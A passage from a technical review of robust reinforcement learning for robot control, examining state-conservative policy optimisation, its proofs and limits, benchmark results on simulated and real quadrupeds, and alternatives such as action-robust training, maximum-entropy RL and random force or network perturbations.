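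A different uncertainty set solves both problems. Under the *∞-Wasserstein distance*, a disturbed distribution is within ε of the nominal one only if every disturbed outcome can be paired with a nominal outcome at most ε away. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024) proves that the worst expectation over such a set equals the nominal expectation of the worst value within ε of each outcome, which is the term E[min U(s′)] in the state-conservative Bellman equation. The proof requires a closed, bounded state space and a mild continuity condition, but not convexity or deterministic dynamics. The state-conservative problem is therefore a robust MDP, though with a different uncertainty set from the one used in its derivation.

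Therefore, if the robot starts within ε of a simulated starting state, and the real dynamics never move it more than ε from a simulated next state, its expected return is at least the state-conservative value. This holds even if the disturbance changes from step to step. The assumption about the dynamics rules out the rare fall in the example, so the guarantee doesn't cover it.

### Convergence of the evaluation

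Let T stand for one application of the right-hand side of the state-conservative Bellman equation to a guess for Q. Kuang and colleagues state correctly that T is a *contraction*, which means that it brings any two guesses closer together by at least a fixed factor. But their printed proof loses the discount factor halfway and ends with

‖TQ₁ − TQ₂‖ ≤ ‖Q₁ − Q₂‖

where ‖·‖ is the largest difference over all states and actions. This shows only that the guesses don't move apart. Adding 1 to every value also satisfies the inequality, and repeating that never settles down.

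The repair is to keep the γ that stands in front of the expectation. For any small slack η > 0, the proof's own steps then give

TQ₁(s, a) − TQ₂(s, a) ≤ γ( ‖Q₁ − Q₂‖ + η )

Since η can be arbitrarily small and Q₁ and Q₂ can swap roles, the distance shrinks to at most γ times its original value. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) proves the corresponding result for robust MDPs, including the factor γ.

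The repaired proof covers the exact minimum, but SC-SAC subtracts a penalty based on the critic's slope. The critic in the earlier example oscillates by 0.1 and has slopes of up to 12.6, so with ε = 0.005 its penalty can differ by 0.063 from that of a flat estimate of 50. Under deterministic dynamics, one update can increase the largest difference between the two value estimates from 0.1 to about 0.117, even after discounting. The penalised update is therefore not a contraction in general, and the proposition doesn't guarantee that training converges. It may still converge, because neural networks rarely learn such fine oscillations and the slowly changing copies of the critic dampen sudden changes.

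### Does each new policy improve on the last?

The policy improvement step has a more serious flaw, because the printed rule uses one action distribution for a whole neighbourhood. For every predicted next state s̃, the proof needs

min over s′ in B(s̃) of E_new[ Q_old(s′, a) ] ≥ min over s′ in B(s̃) of E_old[ Q_old(s′, a) ]

where E_new and E_old average over the actions that the new and old policies take in s′. The rule doesn't imply this. In s′, the new policy uses a compromise that it chose for the box around s′, and part of that box may lie outside B(s̃).

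An example shows that the policy can get worse. A robot approaches a patch of ice and has one action left before the task ends. A long stride earns 10 on dry floor and 0 on ice, while a short step earns 8 on either. The old policy takes the long stride on dry floor and the short step on ice, which is already optimal. With ε = 1 cm, the printed rule also makes the robot take the short step on dry floor whenever the ice is less than 1 cm away, so it earns 8 there instead of 10.

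Suppose the simulator predicts a position 1.5 cm before the ice. The opponent can push the robot to within 0.5 cm of the ice, but not onto it. The old policy would stride from there and earn 10, while the new one takes a short step and earns 8. The proposition is therefore false as printed. Kuang and colleagues use the same rule in the conference version. The rule protects against displacement twice, in the value and again in the choice of action.

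Choosing the best action separately in each moved state repairs the proof:

π_new(· | s′) = argmax over π of E[ Q_old(s′, a) ], with a drawn from π

The new policy then does at least as well as the old one in every s′, as measured by Q_old. Taking the minimum over a box preserves this order, so applying T once under the new policy can't lower Q_old. Because T also preserves order, further applications can't lower the result, and they converge to the new policy's value. Grand-Clément uses the same argument to show that greedy policies are optimal among stationary policies in rectangular robust MDPs.

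The mistake doesn't carry over to how SCPO trains its actor. An actor that maximised its objective in every box, without the linear approximation, would satisfy the required inequality. In theory the actor wouldn't need a penalty, because a policy that takes the best action in each state already has the highest possible minimum in every box. A neural network finds the best actions only approximately, so the penalty may still help in practice.

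### What a slope can miss

The linear approximation ignores curvature, so the penalty is too small where the value function curves downwards and too large where it curves upwards. For example, at the top of the peak U(s) = 10 − 50s², the penalty is zero, although a move of 0.1 lowers the value by 0.5.

The best reply is that ε is small. In this example the error is 50ε², which falls from 0.5 to 0.00125 when ε falls from 0.1 to 0.005. A robot also rarely stays exactly on a peak. If its states are spread evenly within 0.1 of the peak, the average penalty for ε = 0.1 is 0.5, about half of the true average deduction. But a state with 45 coordinates has 45² = 2,025 second-order terms, so the error could be much larger than in one dimension.

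Falls and contacts are a bigger problem because the value can jump. Suppose the value is 50 if a foot clears a step and 10 if it catches. At a clearance of 0.001 standard deviations the slope is zero, so the penalty is too, but an opponent with ε = 0.005 can make the foot catch. A neural critic would blur this jump into a ramp. If the ramp is 0.02 standard deviations wide, its slope is 2,000 and the penalty is 10. Just above the ramp, the penalty is still zero. Near the ramp's lower end, the penalty lowers an estimate of 12 to 2, although no nearby state has a value below 10.

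Soft actor-critic makes this less severe by varying its actions randomly during training, so a foot that passes close to the step sometimes catches on it. The expected value then starts to fall before the edge, which gives the critic a slope to learn. This helps only if the random variation is wide enough to reach the edge.

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Lipschitz-Regularized Critics Lead to Policy Robustness Against Transition Dynamics Uncertainty*, replace the linear formula with a search. They start at the predicted state and move every coordinate by ε/10 in the direction that lowers the value. They do this ten times, recomputing the slopes after each step and staying inside the box. If the search starts slightly to one side of the peak, it reaches the edge of the box and finds the drop, but if it starts exactly at the top, it doesn't move because the slope there is zero. It can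 also miss a jump if the critic is flat on the near side.

They also train the critic to have smaller slopes. They justify this with earlier proofs that smooth rewards, policies and dynamics lead to smooth value functions, but acknowledge that impacts often make robot dynamics discontinuous. Smoothness at each step may not be enough either. If a displacement grows by a factor L per step under the policy, its discounted effect on future rewards can grow like 1 + γL + (γL)² + …, which is finite only if γL is below 1. If a robot is toppling with L = 1.05, γL is 1.04, so the sum diverges and forcing the critic to be flat there could hide a real danger.

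Research on Wasserstein sets helps explain why the penalty should use the local slope. According to *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, if the state space is unbounded and the value function is concave, a first-order Wasserstein set lowers the expected value by exactly ε times the steepest slope anywhere. If ε is the same everywhere, this deduction is the same for every action, so it wouldn't change the robot's choices. For an ∞-Wasserstein set and a smooth value function, the deduction is approximately ε times the average slope at the predicted next states, so it differs between a ledge and an open floor.

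### Which disturbances fit in the box?

On the rail, the guarantee with ε = 0.005 covers a mass 10% too heavy (an error of about 0.0031 per step) but not one 20% too heavy (0.0058). These figures assume the motor pushes with at most 1 N. With 2 N, the 10% heavier mass would cause an error of 0.0063, which is also outside the box. The error has to stay inside the box at every step, so a small average error isn't enough.

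Kuang and colleagues nevertheless tested policies on hoppers with masses up to 60% above or below the nominal value. On the rail, covering these extremes would take an ε of 0.013 for the heaviest mass and 0.052 for the lightest. A rail is a poor model of a hopper, but the comparison suggests that the tests went well beyond the guarantee. Raising ε to cover them may not work, since 0.01 already produced poor hopper policies. Any robustness to such large changes is therefore an empirical finding and doesn't follow from the theorem.

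Chen, Liu and colleagues reply that the policies behave more conservatively than ordinary ones even when the disturbance exceeds ε. That is plausible, because a policy that avoids steep regions should also lose less after a larger displacement. With an extra assumption, it is possible to prove a limit on the loss. Suppose the real dynamics move each next state by up to δ > ε, and the absolute slopes of the state-conservative value function never add up to more than L_U. Part of each displacement, up to ε, is already included in the value. The rest costs at most L_U(δ − ε) per step, so the real return is at least the state-conservative value minus

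γ L_U (δ − ε) / (1 − γ)

For γ = 0.99 and L_U = 6.5, the slope sum from the earlier worked example, a mass 20% too heavy reduces a value of 50 by at most about 0.5. With δ = 0.05, the limit on the reduction is 29. These limits require L_U to hold everywhere the robot might go, including states where it is about to fall. The penalty discourages steep slopes in the training states, but it sets no upper limit on them.

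### Impossible states and an opponent with too much freedom

The guarantee still holds when the box includes impossible states, such as those with a stretched gravity vector, because a larger set can only lower the worst value. But these states can make the policy too cautious.

Chen, Liu and colleagues exclude some of these states. Their controller for the four-legged Unitree Go2 receives 70 numbers per step, of which 43 are commands, previous actions and clock signals. The robot's software sets these 43, so the search disturbs only the body's orientation and the joint angles and speeds. SC-SAC could likewise omit the slopes for software-set numbers from its sum, but the remaining coordinates could still form impossible combinations.

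The same box can also be too narrow. For example, if a command on the rail takes effect one step late, just as the motor switches from a full push to full braking, the mass gains 0.01 m/s instead of losing 0.01 m/s. The error is 0.02 m/s, or 0.069 standard deviations, which is 14 times the usual ε. An ε of 0.069 would cover this delay, but it would also let the opponent take away 0.02 m/s at every step. The motor can add only half that, so no policy could keep the mass moving forward.

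The opponent may also change direction at every step, whereas a real modelling error, such as a leg that is heavier than expected, stays fixed. Some of this freedom is needed for a simple Bellman equation. Grand-Clément proves that such an equation gives the correct robust value for all rewards, discount factors and starting distributions only if the uncertainty set is rectangular, ignoring dynamics that lie between others in the set, which the opponent never needs to choose. *Policy Gradient for Continuous-Time Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) points out that sets based on underlying parameters can be narrower and less conservative, which is a reason to study non-rectangular sets even though they are harder to work with.

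Another objection is that the opponent knows the robot's action. *On the Foundation of Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2023) illustrates this with a shop whose opponent could make demand low after a large order and high after a small one. Letting the opponent see only the current stock may be more realistic. For a robot, a gust of wind doesn't depend on the command, but the error from a wrong mass does, because it grows with the force. Hiding the action from the opponent would therefore exclude some real disturbances.

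*Robust Reinforcement Learning with Wasserstein Constraint* (2020) proves that in rectangular problems the opponent can do the most harm with one fixed set of disturbed dynamics, without changing its behaviour over time. But fixed dynamics can still give the mass a different weight in each state, so the extra pessimism remains.

*Time-Constrained Robust MDPs* (2024) instead limits how quickly the opponent can change the dynamics. In its experiments, policies trained this way outperformed those from two established adversarial methods, even in tests without that limit. This suggests that training against a more restricted opponent can work better, although the experiments did not include the state-conservative penalty.

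## How robust were value-penalised policies in their authors' tests?

In 2021, Kuang and colleagues tested SC-SAC on simulated robots, with disturbances far larger than their theory covers. A year later, Zhang and colleagues tested their uncertainty set regulariser, including on a real four-legged robot. The penalised policies did better than ordinary soft actor-critic (SAC) in most of these tests, but by a large margin on only some tasks.

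### SC-SAC with altered mass and friction

Kuang and colleagues used four standard tasks in the physics simulator MuJoCo. A one-legged hopper, a two-legged walker and a half cheetah have to move forward, and in the inverted double pendulum a cart has to balance two poles, one hinged on top of the other. They trained each algorithm in the unaltered simulator with five random seeds, for a million steps per run (200,000 for the pendulum). After training, they changed the robots' mass and friction together over a grid of values.

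For each point on the grid, they picked four policies at random from the last 10,000 steps of each of the five training runs and ran each policy for eight episodes, for a total of 160. Picking at random kept them from choosing a lucky moment in training. But because the episodes come from only five training runs, they are weaker evidence than 160 independent results.

The table lists the ranges in the version that Kuang and colleagues published in 2022, as multiples of the normal value.

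| Task | Mass | Friction | Colour scale for returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 0.2 to 1.6 | 0.7 to 1.3 | 1,000 to 3,000 |
| Walker | 0.5 to 1.3 | 0.4 to 1.8 | 3,000 to 5,000 |
| Half cheetah | 0.6 to 1.3 | 0.1 to 2.7 | 4,000 to 9,000 |
| Double pendulum | 0.6 to 2.6 | 0.4 to 2.4 | 3,000 to 10,000 |

They report that SC-SAC was more robust than SAC on these grids. They show the returns only as colours, with no table of averages, so the size of the advantage is hard to judge. Judging by the hopper's colour scale, the worst combinations of mass and friction seem to reduce a policy's return by very roughly two thirds.

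In the unaltered simulator, SC-SAC learned about as fast as SAC and reached almost the same return on all four tasks. This is a good result for a robust method, because training for the worst case often lowers performance under normal conditions.

The corners of the grids are extreme, so Kuang and colleagues also ran 100,000 episodes per task with mass and friction drawn from bell curves. For the hopper, the standard deviation was 20% for mass and 10% for friction, with a cut-off at three standard deviations, so its mass was within 20% of normal in about two thirds of episodes. On the hopper, walker and half cheetah tasks, SC-SAC's returns were still more concentrated at the high end than SAC's.

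For the double pendulum, the two algorithms had similar distributions of returns. Kuang and colleagues explain that only very large changes hurt performance on this task, and sampling from the bell curve rarely produces them. The heaviest pendulum in this test had 1.6 times its normal mass, compared with 2.6 times on the grid. The ordinary policy was already robust to most of the sampled changes, so the penalty could add little.

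Kuang and colleagues chose the widths of the bell curves after seeing the results on the grids, so that performance would drop markedly near the cut-off. This helps reveal differences between algorithms, but the resulting distributions don't predict how often a real robot would fail.

### Against an opponent and against randomisation

Kuang and colleagues also compared SC-SAC with PR-SAC, a version of SAC that trains against an opponent. The opponent interferes with the robot's action with a probability of 10%. They had to train this opponent without SAC's entropy bonus. When the bonus was included, the opponent minimised it along with the rest of SAC's objective, and because the bonus has no lower limit, the value estimates diverged to minus infinity.

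SC-SAC earned higher average returns than PR-SAC on most tasks. PR-SAC also did worse than SAC in the unaltered simulator on several of them, which probably explains part of the difference. The comparison slightly favours SC-SAC, because Kuang and colleagues searched for the best ε on the hopper but kept the opponent's settings from the original implementation.

The comparison with domain randomisation is more relevant to unforeseen disturbances. Kuang and colleagues trained one policy with random masses and another with random friction, over the full ranges in the table, and then changed one parameter at a time. Each randomised policy handled changes to its own parameter well but changes to the other poorly. SC-SAC handled both, although neither had been varied in its training.

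This result is evidence against the argument that a randomised family may imitate an unlisted disturbance well enough. For the hopper it did not, and a simple calculation suggests why. A foot slips when the horizontal force on it exceeds the friction coefficient times the vertical force. For the same movement, both forces are proportional to the robot's mass, so a heavier or lighter hopper slips no sooner. Random masses therefore give the policy little practice for a slippery floor.

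The published comparison covers only two cases, the hopper with altered friction and the double pendulum with altered mass. The pendulum never touches a floor, so friction probably has little effect on it, and the policy trained with random friction may have had almost the same training as ordinary SAC. An engineer would also normally randomise both mass and friction. A harder test would compare SC-SAC with a policy trained that way, and then add a change absent from both policies' training, such as a motor delay.

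### Which part of the penalty matters?

Kuang and colleagues removed the critic's penalty and the actor's penalty in turn and tested each version on all four tasks. They conclude that both penalties contribute to robustness. The actor's penalty is redundant in theory, so it probably compensates for imperfect training.

The range of ε that worked on the hopper, from 0.001 to 0.005, also worked on the half cheetah and the double pendulum. An ε of 0.01 harmed the hopper's performance even in the unaltered simulator.

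The good results at 0.001 are surprising because, on the rail, this ε covers a mass only 3% too heavy, compared with about 17% for 0.005. If SC-SAC were robust because its box contained the disturbances, the smaller box should have protected the hopper much less. The similar results suggest instead that even a weak penalty steers training away from policies that depend on steep parts of the value function. Perhaps any mild restraint on the networks, such as a penalty on large weights, would also have helped, but Kuang and colleagues did not test this.

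The researchers tuned ε on the hopper, which was also a test task, so the hopper results may somewhat overstate how robust the policies are. The walker and half cheetah results are better evidence because ε was not tuned separately for those tasks.

### The uncertainty set regulariser on six tasks

Zhang and colleagues used the Real-World RL suite, a collection of simulated robots whose physical parameters a researcher can change. They trained policies for six tasks: balancing a pole on a cart, swinging the pole up from below, making a two-legged robot stand and walk, and making a four-legged robot walk and run. As with SC-SAC, they trained the policies only in the unaltered simulator.

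Each robot had four test parameters, such as the length of a limb or the damping of the joints. Zhang and colleagues changed one parameter at a time, to 20 different values, and ran 100 episodes at each value. They used the 10% quantile of the returns, which is the return that 90% of episodes exceed. If R(v) is this return when the parameter has the value v, their score is

Robust-AUC = (area under R(v) from v_min to v_max) / (v_max − v_min)

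This is simply the average of R(v) over the tested range. The highest possible score is 1,000.

The score depends heavily on the range of values tested. The pole's normal mass is 0.1, and the range goes up to 10. With 20 evenly spaced values, the second-lightest pole weighs about six times as much as the normal one, so the score contains almost no information about a pole that is 20% too heavy, the kind of error an engineer would usually worry about. The quadruped's shins similarly ranged from their normal length to eight times that length.

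A single bad training run can also produce a low Robust-AUC. The 100 episodes come from five runs with 20 episodes each. If one run produces a policy worse than the others, its episodes make up the worst 20%, and the 10% quantile falls in the middle of them. Zhang and colleagues measure uncertainty by the area between the 5% and 15% quantiles, which would then come from the same bad run. A high Robust-AUC therefore shows that all five runs went reasonably well.

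They compared six versions of SAC: the ordinary algorithm, two with a penalty on the value network's weights, two with an uncertainty set of fixed shape, and one with the adversarial uncertainty set. The L1 weight penalty uses the sum of the absolute weights, and the L2 penalty uses their Euclidean length. Both are useful controls because they constrain the network without using any information about disturbances.

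The next table gives the average of the four published scores for each task.

| Task | Ordinary SAC | L1 weight penalty | L2 weight penalty | Adversarial uncertainty set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pole balancing | 894 | 893 | 895 | 892 |
| Pole swing-up | 367 | 333 | 366 | 403 |
| Walker standing | 664 | 596 | 617 | 647 |
| Walker walking | 516 | 384 | 552 | 533 |
| Quadruped walking | 581 | 657 | 649 | 732 |
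| Quadruped running | 387 | 488 | 396 | 459 |

The adversarial set scored higher than ordinary SAC in 20 of the 24 combinations of task and parameter. The average gain was 43 points overall, but 112 points over the eight quadruped combinations and only 9 over the other 16.

Individual scores varied even more. When the friction under the quadruped changed, the adversarial set scored higher than ordinary SAC at walking (969.7 against 683.8) but lower at running (537.2 against 654.4). It also scored lower on the standing walker when joint damping changed (514.8 against 607.2).

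Zhang and colleagues rank the six versions by their average position over the four parameters of each task. The adversarial set came first on four tasks. On walker walking, the L2 weight penalty was slightly ahead, at 2.0 to 2.25. On quadruped running, the paper lists the adversarial set and the L1 weight penalty as tied at 3.0, but the printed scores give the L1 penalty an average rank of 2.5, which puts it first.

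A penalty that ignores the dynamics sometimes worked as well as one derived from a robust MDP. Zhang and colleagues suggest that many of the quadruped's inputs are redundant and that weight penalties help the network ignore them. But the weight penalties were less reliable than the adversarial set, which never came last in the 24 combinations. The L1 penalty came last in all four walker-walking tests.

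With the adversarial set, an update of the value network took 47% to 58% longer than in ordinary SAC, depending on the robot. SC-SAC's increase of about 32% is for a whole training step, so it isn't directly comparable.

### When several parameters change, or keep changing

Real robots rarely differ from a simulator in just one parameter, so Zhang and colleagues also changed all four parameters together on three tasks, in steps from zero to the largest allowed change.

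| Task | Ordinary SAC | Adversarial uncertainty set |
|---|---|---|
| Pole swing-up | 867.4 | 881.4 |
| Walker standing | 254.0 | 267.0 |
| Quadruped walking | 523.0 | 534.6 |

The adversarial set was best on all three tasks, but only by 12 to 14 points. With one altered parameter, its advantage on the walking quadruped had averaged 151 points. The test may have been so hard towards the end that every policy failed, which would shrink the differences between them.

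Zhang and colleagues write that all methods became less robust with several changes, but on the swing-up task ordinary SAC scored higher with four disturbances at once than with any single one, where its scores ranged from 137 to 784. This is puzzling, because four disturbances should not be easier than one. The two sets of scores may differ in some way that the paper doesn't explain, so comparing methods within each test is safer than comparing scores between tests.

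In another experiment, the quadruped's parameters drifted randomly at every time step. The L1 weight penalty was the most robust, and the adversarial set was in the top two for three of the four parameters. This is a little disappointing for the adversarial set, because its equation also allows the parameters to change at every step, though always to the worst values. Zhang and colleagues explain that random drift rarely reaches the extremes, so a less cautious policy does better.

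### Trials on a real quadruped

Zhang and colleagues ran their hardware tests on the Unitree A1, a four-legged robot with 12 motors. They used a different simulator, Bullet, to train one set of policies to stand up and another to walk, then copied both sets to the robot without further training. The policies received joint angles, body orientation and previous actions from the last three time steps. This short history could help a policy detect when a command had taken effect late.

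The real robot differed from the simulator in several ways. The simulated robot had a mass of 12 kg, while Zhang and colleagues give a range of 10 to 14 kg for the real one. They also list a possible 20% error in motor strength and a sensor delay of up to 40 milliseconds, longer than one 33-millisecond control step.

Each method had 50 trials. In simulation, ordinary SAC and SAC with the adversarial set learned to stand almost perfectly. On the real robot, the policy with the adversarial set still stood, but the ordinary one failed to reach a standing position. This is the clearest hardware success for a value penalty in either study.

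Walking transferred less well. With the ordinary policy, the robot hardly moved its legs. With the adversarial-set policy, it repeatedly bent and moved all four legs and reached a higher speed, but performed clearly worse than in simulation. Zhang and colleagues blame noisy and delayed estimates of position and velocity, along with the differences in the robot's physical parameters.

The reward makes the walking returns harder to interpret. It gives the full 1 point per step for a forward speed between 0.5 and 1 m/s, but it also gives 0.5 points for standing still. A robot that never walks can therefore earn about 500 over a 1,000-step episode, half the maximum, which may look like partial success. The descriptions of the robot's movements are more informative than the score.

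Zhang and colleagues also trained policies with domain randomisation. They used the same ranges for mass, motor strength, friction and delay as they list for the real robot, so randomisation benefited from a good guess about the mismatch. Even so, the adversarial set could replace randomisation for standing, though randomisation did better for walking.

In earlier work on the robot, they had found that training failed even in simulation if they randomised the gains of the motor controllers over a wide range, and that the policy didn't transfer if they used a narrow range. The regulariser has the advantage of avoiding this choice. But its strength also needed tuning, and the best values for standing and walking differed by a factor of ten.

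Fifty trials are enough to show that a policy stands reliably, but not how much of the result depends on luck in training. The trials also involved only one type of robot and two tasks. SC-SAC was not tested on a real robot in its original study, and its penalty differs from the regulariser's, so the A1's success can't simply count as evidence for both methods.

### What followed

Both studies are dated as of late 2026. Each compared its methods with a few alternatives, in tests run by its own authors. Later papers have used parts of both studies without exactly repeating either.

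Chen, Liu and colleagues used Kuang's penalty as a baseline for their own method, which searches for the worst nearby state. They added both to PPO, a common algorithm that learns only from data collected by the current policy. They trained policies for a cart-pole and a simulated four-legged "ant" with four random seeds each, then scaled mass and friction between 0.2 and 1.8 times their normal values, in 121 combinations.

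On the cart-pole, the algorithms did equally well at most masses. But when the mass was 20%, 36% or 52% of normal, the versions that searched for the worst state got more reward than ordinary PPO and PPO with the slope penalty. On the ant, combining the search with a penalty that made the critic smoother worked best. This combination did better than the other algorithms when the ant was light and the floor had normal or high friction, and it reached a higher reward during training.

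Chen, Liu and colleagues argue that the slope penalty works less well when the neighbourhood is large and the critic's slopes are inaccurate. Their results are consistent with this but don't show that SC-SAC itself is weak. Their own method uses the worst nearby state only to train the actor, while the critic learns ordinary returns. If their version of Kuang's penalty works the same way, it lacks the critic penalty that Kuang and colleagues found important.

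*UDUC* (Zhang, Hoffman and Boedecker, 2024) also used the Robust-AUC score. It trained several neural networks to predict a robot's next state and encouraged them to disagree, so the policy would practise on a wider variety of dynamics. Like the earlier regulariser, the method needs only one training environment. It was the most robust in most tests on a simulated walker and a humanoid. But the comparison included only other methods that learn a model of the dynamics, so it doesn't show whether UDUC improves on the uncertainty set regulariser.

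Other recent work still uses ordinary SAC as its main baseline. Cui and colleagues, for instance, report DR-SAC's gains over SAC. Those gains can't be compared with those of SC-SAC or the uncertainty set regulariser, because the tasks, disturbances and training data differ. Shared benchmarks such as *RobustRLlib* (2026), which runs SAC, PPO and several robust algorithms in one framework, make fairer comparisons possible.

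## Which other methods need no model of the disturbance?

State-conservative optimisation prepares a policy for displaced states, whatever the cause. Other methods make training harder by interfering with the policy's actions, rewarding randomness in those actions, applying random forces or giving extra weight to episodes that go badly. These methods can all work without a list of uncertain physical parameters, but each assumes something about the form or size of the disturbance.

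### Interfering with the action

Tessler, Efroni and Mannor (2019), in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control*, let an opponent interfere with the policy's commands. In their probabilistic version, the opponent takes over with probability α at each step and chooses the action itself. In their noisy version, the robot always executes the mixture

(1 − α)a + αā

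where a is the policy's action and ā is the opponent's. In both versions, training looks for the policy with the highest return against the worst opponent.

In the probabilistic version, the value of a state under the best policy is

V(s) = (1 − α) max over a of Q(s, a) + α min over a of Q(s, a)

The policy therefore learns to avoid states in which one wrong action does great harm. Suppose the best action beside a ledge is worth 50 and the worst is worth 0. With α = 0.1, the state is worth 45. If the best and worst actions on an open floor are worth 49.9 and 49, that state is worth 49.81, so the robot prefers the floor.

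Tessler and colleagues prove that the probabilistic version is a robust MDP with a rectangular uncertainty set. The set resembles the contamination sets of Wang and Zou, except that the opponent can send the robot only to states that some action can reach. This restriction determines which physical changes the method covers.

The motor on the 1 kg mass on the rail can push or brake with up to 1 N. If the policy pushes at full force and the opponent brakes at full force, the noisy version with α = 0.1 leaves 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 N. The mass then accelerates as a 1.25 kg mass would under the full 1 N. The probabilistic version gives the same average force by reversing the motor in one step out of ten. Tessler and colleagues accordingly compare the noisy version to a wrong mass and the probabilistic one to sudden pushes.

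A lighter mass is harder to imitate, because at full push a 0.8 kg mass accelerates as the 1 kg mass would under 1.25 N, which is more than the motor can supply. The opponent in the noisy version also has trouble imitating a late command. If the policy switches from full push to full braking but the motor keeps pushing for one more step, the force during that step is +1 N. With α = 0.1, the opponent can only weaken the braking from −1 N to −0.8 N. The opponent also can't imitate a gust of wind that changes the path of a hopping robot's centre of mass in mid-air, because no joint torque can change that path while the robot is off the ground.

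Tessler and colleagues trained the actor and the opponent with DDPG, an actor-critic algorithm with a deterministic policy. They compared values of α from 0.01 to 0.2 on MuJoCo's hopper with altered masses. The probabilistic version worked best with α between 0.1 and 0.15, while the noisy version's results showed no clear pattern. With α = 0.1, both versions beat ordinary DDPG on most of the other robots, often even without a disturbance.

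The hopper results are weaker evidence than the others because Tessler and colleagues chose the settings partly by using the altered masses. On the inverted pendulum, the probabilistic version did worse than ordinary DDPG, perhaps because the opponent was too strong for the policy to learn to balance. Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that the method can't handle every worst case, but they consider it an advantage that the user has to choose only α and not a set of models.

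### Rewarding randomness

Soft actor-critic already trains with varied actions because its entropy bonus rewards them. *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems* (Eysenbach and Levine, 2021) investigates which disturbances this bonus protects against.

They start with rewards. For a fixed policy, they show that the return plus the entropy bonus equals the worst return over a set of altered rewards r̃. The set limits the average of ln ∫ exp(r − r̃) da, added up over the episode, so an opponent can't lower the reward of any action too much. They then treat a change in the dynamics as a change in the reward. The new dynamics p̃ belong to the covered set if

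E[ Σ ln ∬ p(s′ | s, a) / p̃(s′ | s, a) da ds′ ] ≤ ε

The sum runs over the T steps of an episode. The ratio is large when an outcome that was likely in training becomes unlikely. For every p̃ in the set, with positive rewards,

return under p̃ ≥ T exp( J_ent − ε )

Here J_ent is the maximum-entropy objective with the reward r replaced by (ln r)/T plus the entropy of the next state. The logarithm makes the new reward more pessimistic. Making the policy more random raises J_ent, which allows a larger ε.

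The published bound is wrong because it leaves out −ε. Suppose an episode has one step, one state and two actions that each earn 1. A policy that picks each action with equal probability has J_ent = ln 2, so the published bound is 2. The policy earns only 1, or 1.69 with the entropy bonus. The corrected bound follows from Jensen's inequality.

The covered set has little to do with wrong masses or worn joints. The theorem requires next-state distributions with finite entropy, which excludes deterministic simulators with continuous states, such as the rail. Even with noise, the guarantee can be very weak. In one of Eysenbach and Levine's examples, states and actions range from −10 to 10 and the noise has a standard deviation of 1. If the dynamics don't change, the ratio is 1 everywhere and the double integral is 400, so each step uses up ln 400 ≈ 6.0 of ε. The entropies of the policy and the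 next state add at most about 4.4 per step to J_ent. The guaranteed return therefore shrinks by a factor of about 5 per step and is close to zero after 100 steps.

Eysenbach and Levine acknowledge that their set of disturbances differs from the usual sets, such as those based on KL divergence, and that maximum-entropy policies may not be robust over the usual sets.

The experiments are more encouraging than the theory. Eysenbach and Levine trained policies to insert a peg into a hole, then searched for the most harmful displacement of the hole. With small displacements, ordinary and maximum-entropy training both succeeded nearly every time. At 1.5 and 2 cm, only the maximum-entropy policy succeeded, and beyond that neither did. The maximum-entropy policy had learned many routes to the hole, while the ordinary policy always took the same one. On simulated robots with altered masses, maximum-entropy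 training was at least competitive with both of Tessler and colleagues' methods.

These benefits required a large weight on the entropy bonus. If the program adjusts the weight automatically, the user chooses the target level of randomness instead. Ordinary soft actor-critic failed on the real Unitree A1, which shows that the usual bonus cannot replace other protection.

### Random forces and torques

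An opponent requires a second policy, and its training can fail. Random forces avoid this problem. Valassakis, Ding and Johns (2020), in *Crossing the Gap*, add a random force f to the simulator's equation of motion at every time step:

M(q)v̇ + c(q, v) = τ + f

Here q and v are the positions and velocities of the joints and objects, M contains the masses and inertias, c collects terms such as gravity, and τ contains the motor torques and contact forces. The user sets one range of forces for each direction of movement, which meant 7 to 13 ranges per task. Domain randomisation of the same tasks involved 31 to 67 parameters.

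They trained a Sawyer robot arm in simulation to reach a point, push a block and tilt a plate so that an object slides to a target. The table gives the success rates of policies without memory on the real arm, over 21 trials each for reaching and pushing and 7 for sliding.

| Task | No randomisation | Domain randomisation | Random forces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 19% | 62% | 86% |
| Pushing | 19% | 33% | 81% |
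| Sliding | 0% | 0% | 14% |

The single success at sliding is weak evidence. For pushing, the policy trained with domain randomisation succeeded only 55% of the time even in simulation, so part of its deficit on the real arm comes from unsuccessful training. Valassakis and colleagues conclude only that random forces worked no worse than more complicated methods. Random forces were also easier to use, since tuning them took a few hours, compared with several days for domain randomisation.

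But Valassakis and colleagues ran a simple fixed controller on the real arm and adjusted the forces until the simulated movements varied about as much as the real ones. An engineer without the target machine would have to guess the force ranges.

Forces that change randomly at every step also imitate a lasting error poorly, because they largely cancel out. On the rail, random forces of up to 0.167 N in either direction typically change the speed by only about 0.01 m/s over 100 steps, compared with 0.167 m/s for the steady force that imitates a mass 20% too heavy.

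A *random network adversary* produces more persistent disturbances. It is a neural network that is given new random weights for each episode and never trained. Its output depends on the state, so it disturbs the robot in a consistent way until the episode ends. OpenAI used one to train its robot hand in *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues, 2019). *DeXtreme* (2022), a project on turning a cube in a robot hand, mixes the network's action with the policy's using the same formula as the noisy version of Tessler and colleagues. An automatic randomisation procedure sets α in that formula.

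Cha, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection*, add the outputs of random neural networks directly to the joint torques. They extend the equivalence between extra mass on the rail and an opposing force to a whole robot, and show that randomising masses, friction or motor strength amounts to adding torques that depend on the state. Randomisation can produce only the torques that the simulator's formulas allow, whereas a neural network can also produce others, such as those of a springy joint.

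Their networks have two hidden layers of 32 units and receive new random weights in every episode. The output is limited to 50 Nm per joint and 80 N of force on the body. Half of the simulated robots train without disturbance so they can learn a proper gait. The critic receives the true disturbance as an input, but the policy doesn't.

Cha and colleagues tested the method on TOCABI, a humanoid robot that is 180 cm tall and weighs about 100 kg. They compared it with domain randomisation and with an extended form of random force injection. For the main tests, they trained three policies per method. In the first three rows of the table, the robot was commanded to walk forward at 0.8 m/s.

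| Test | Domain randomisation | Random forces | Random networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator without changes, average speed | 0.42 m/s | 0.72 m/s | 0.83 m/s |
| Springs added to the joints, average speed | 0.00 m/s | 0.06 m/s | 0.36 m/s |
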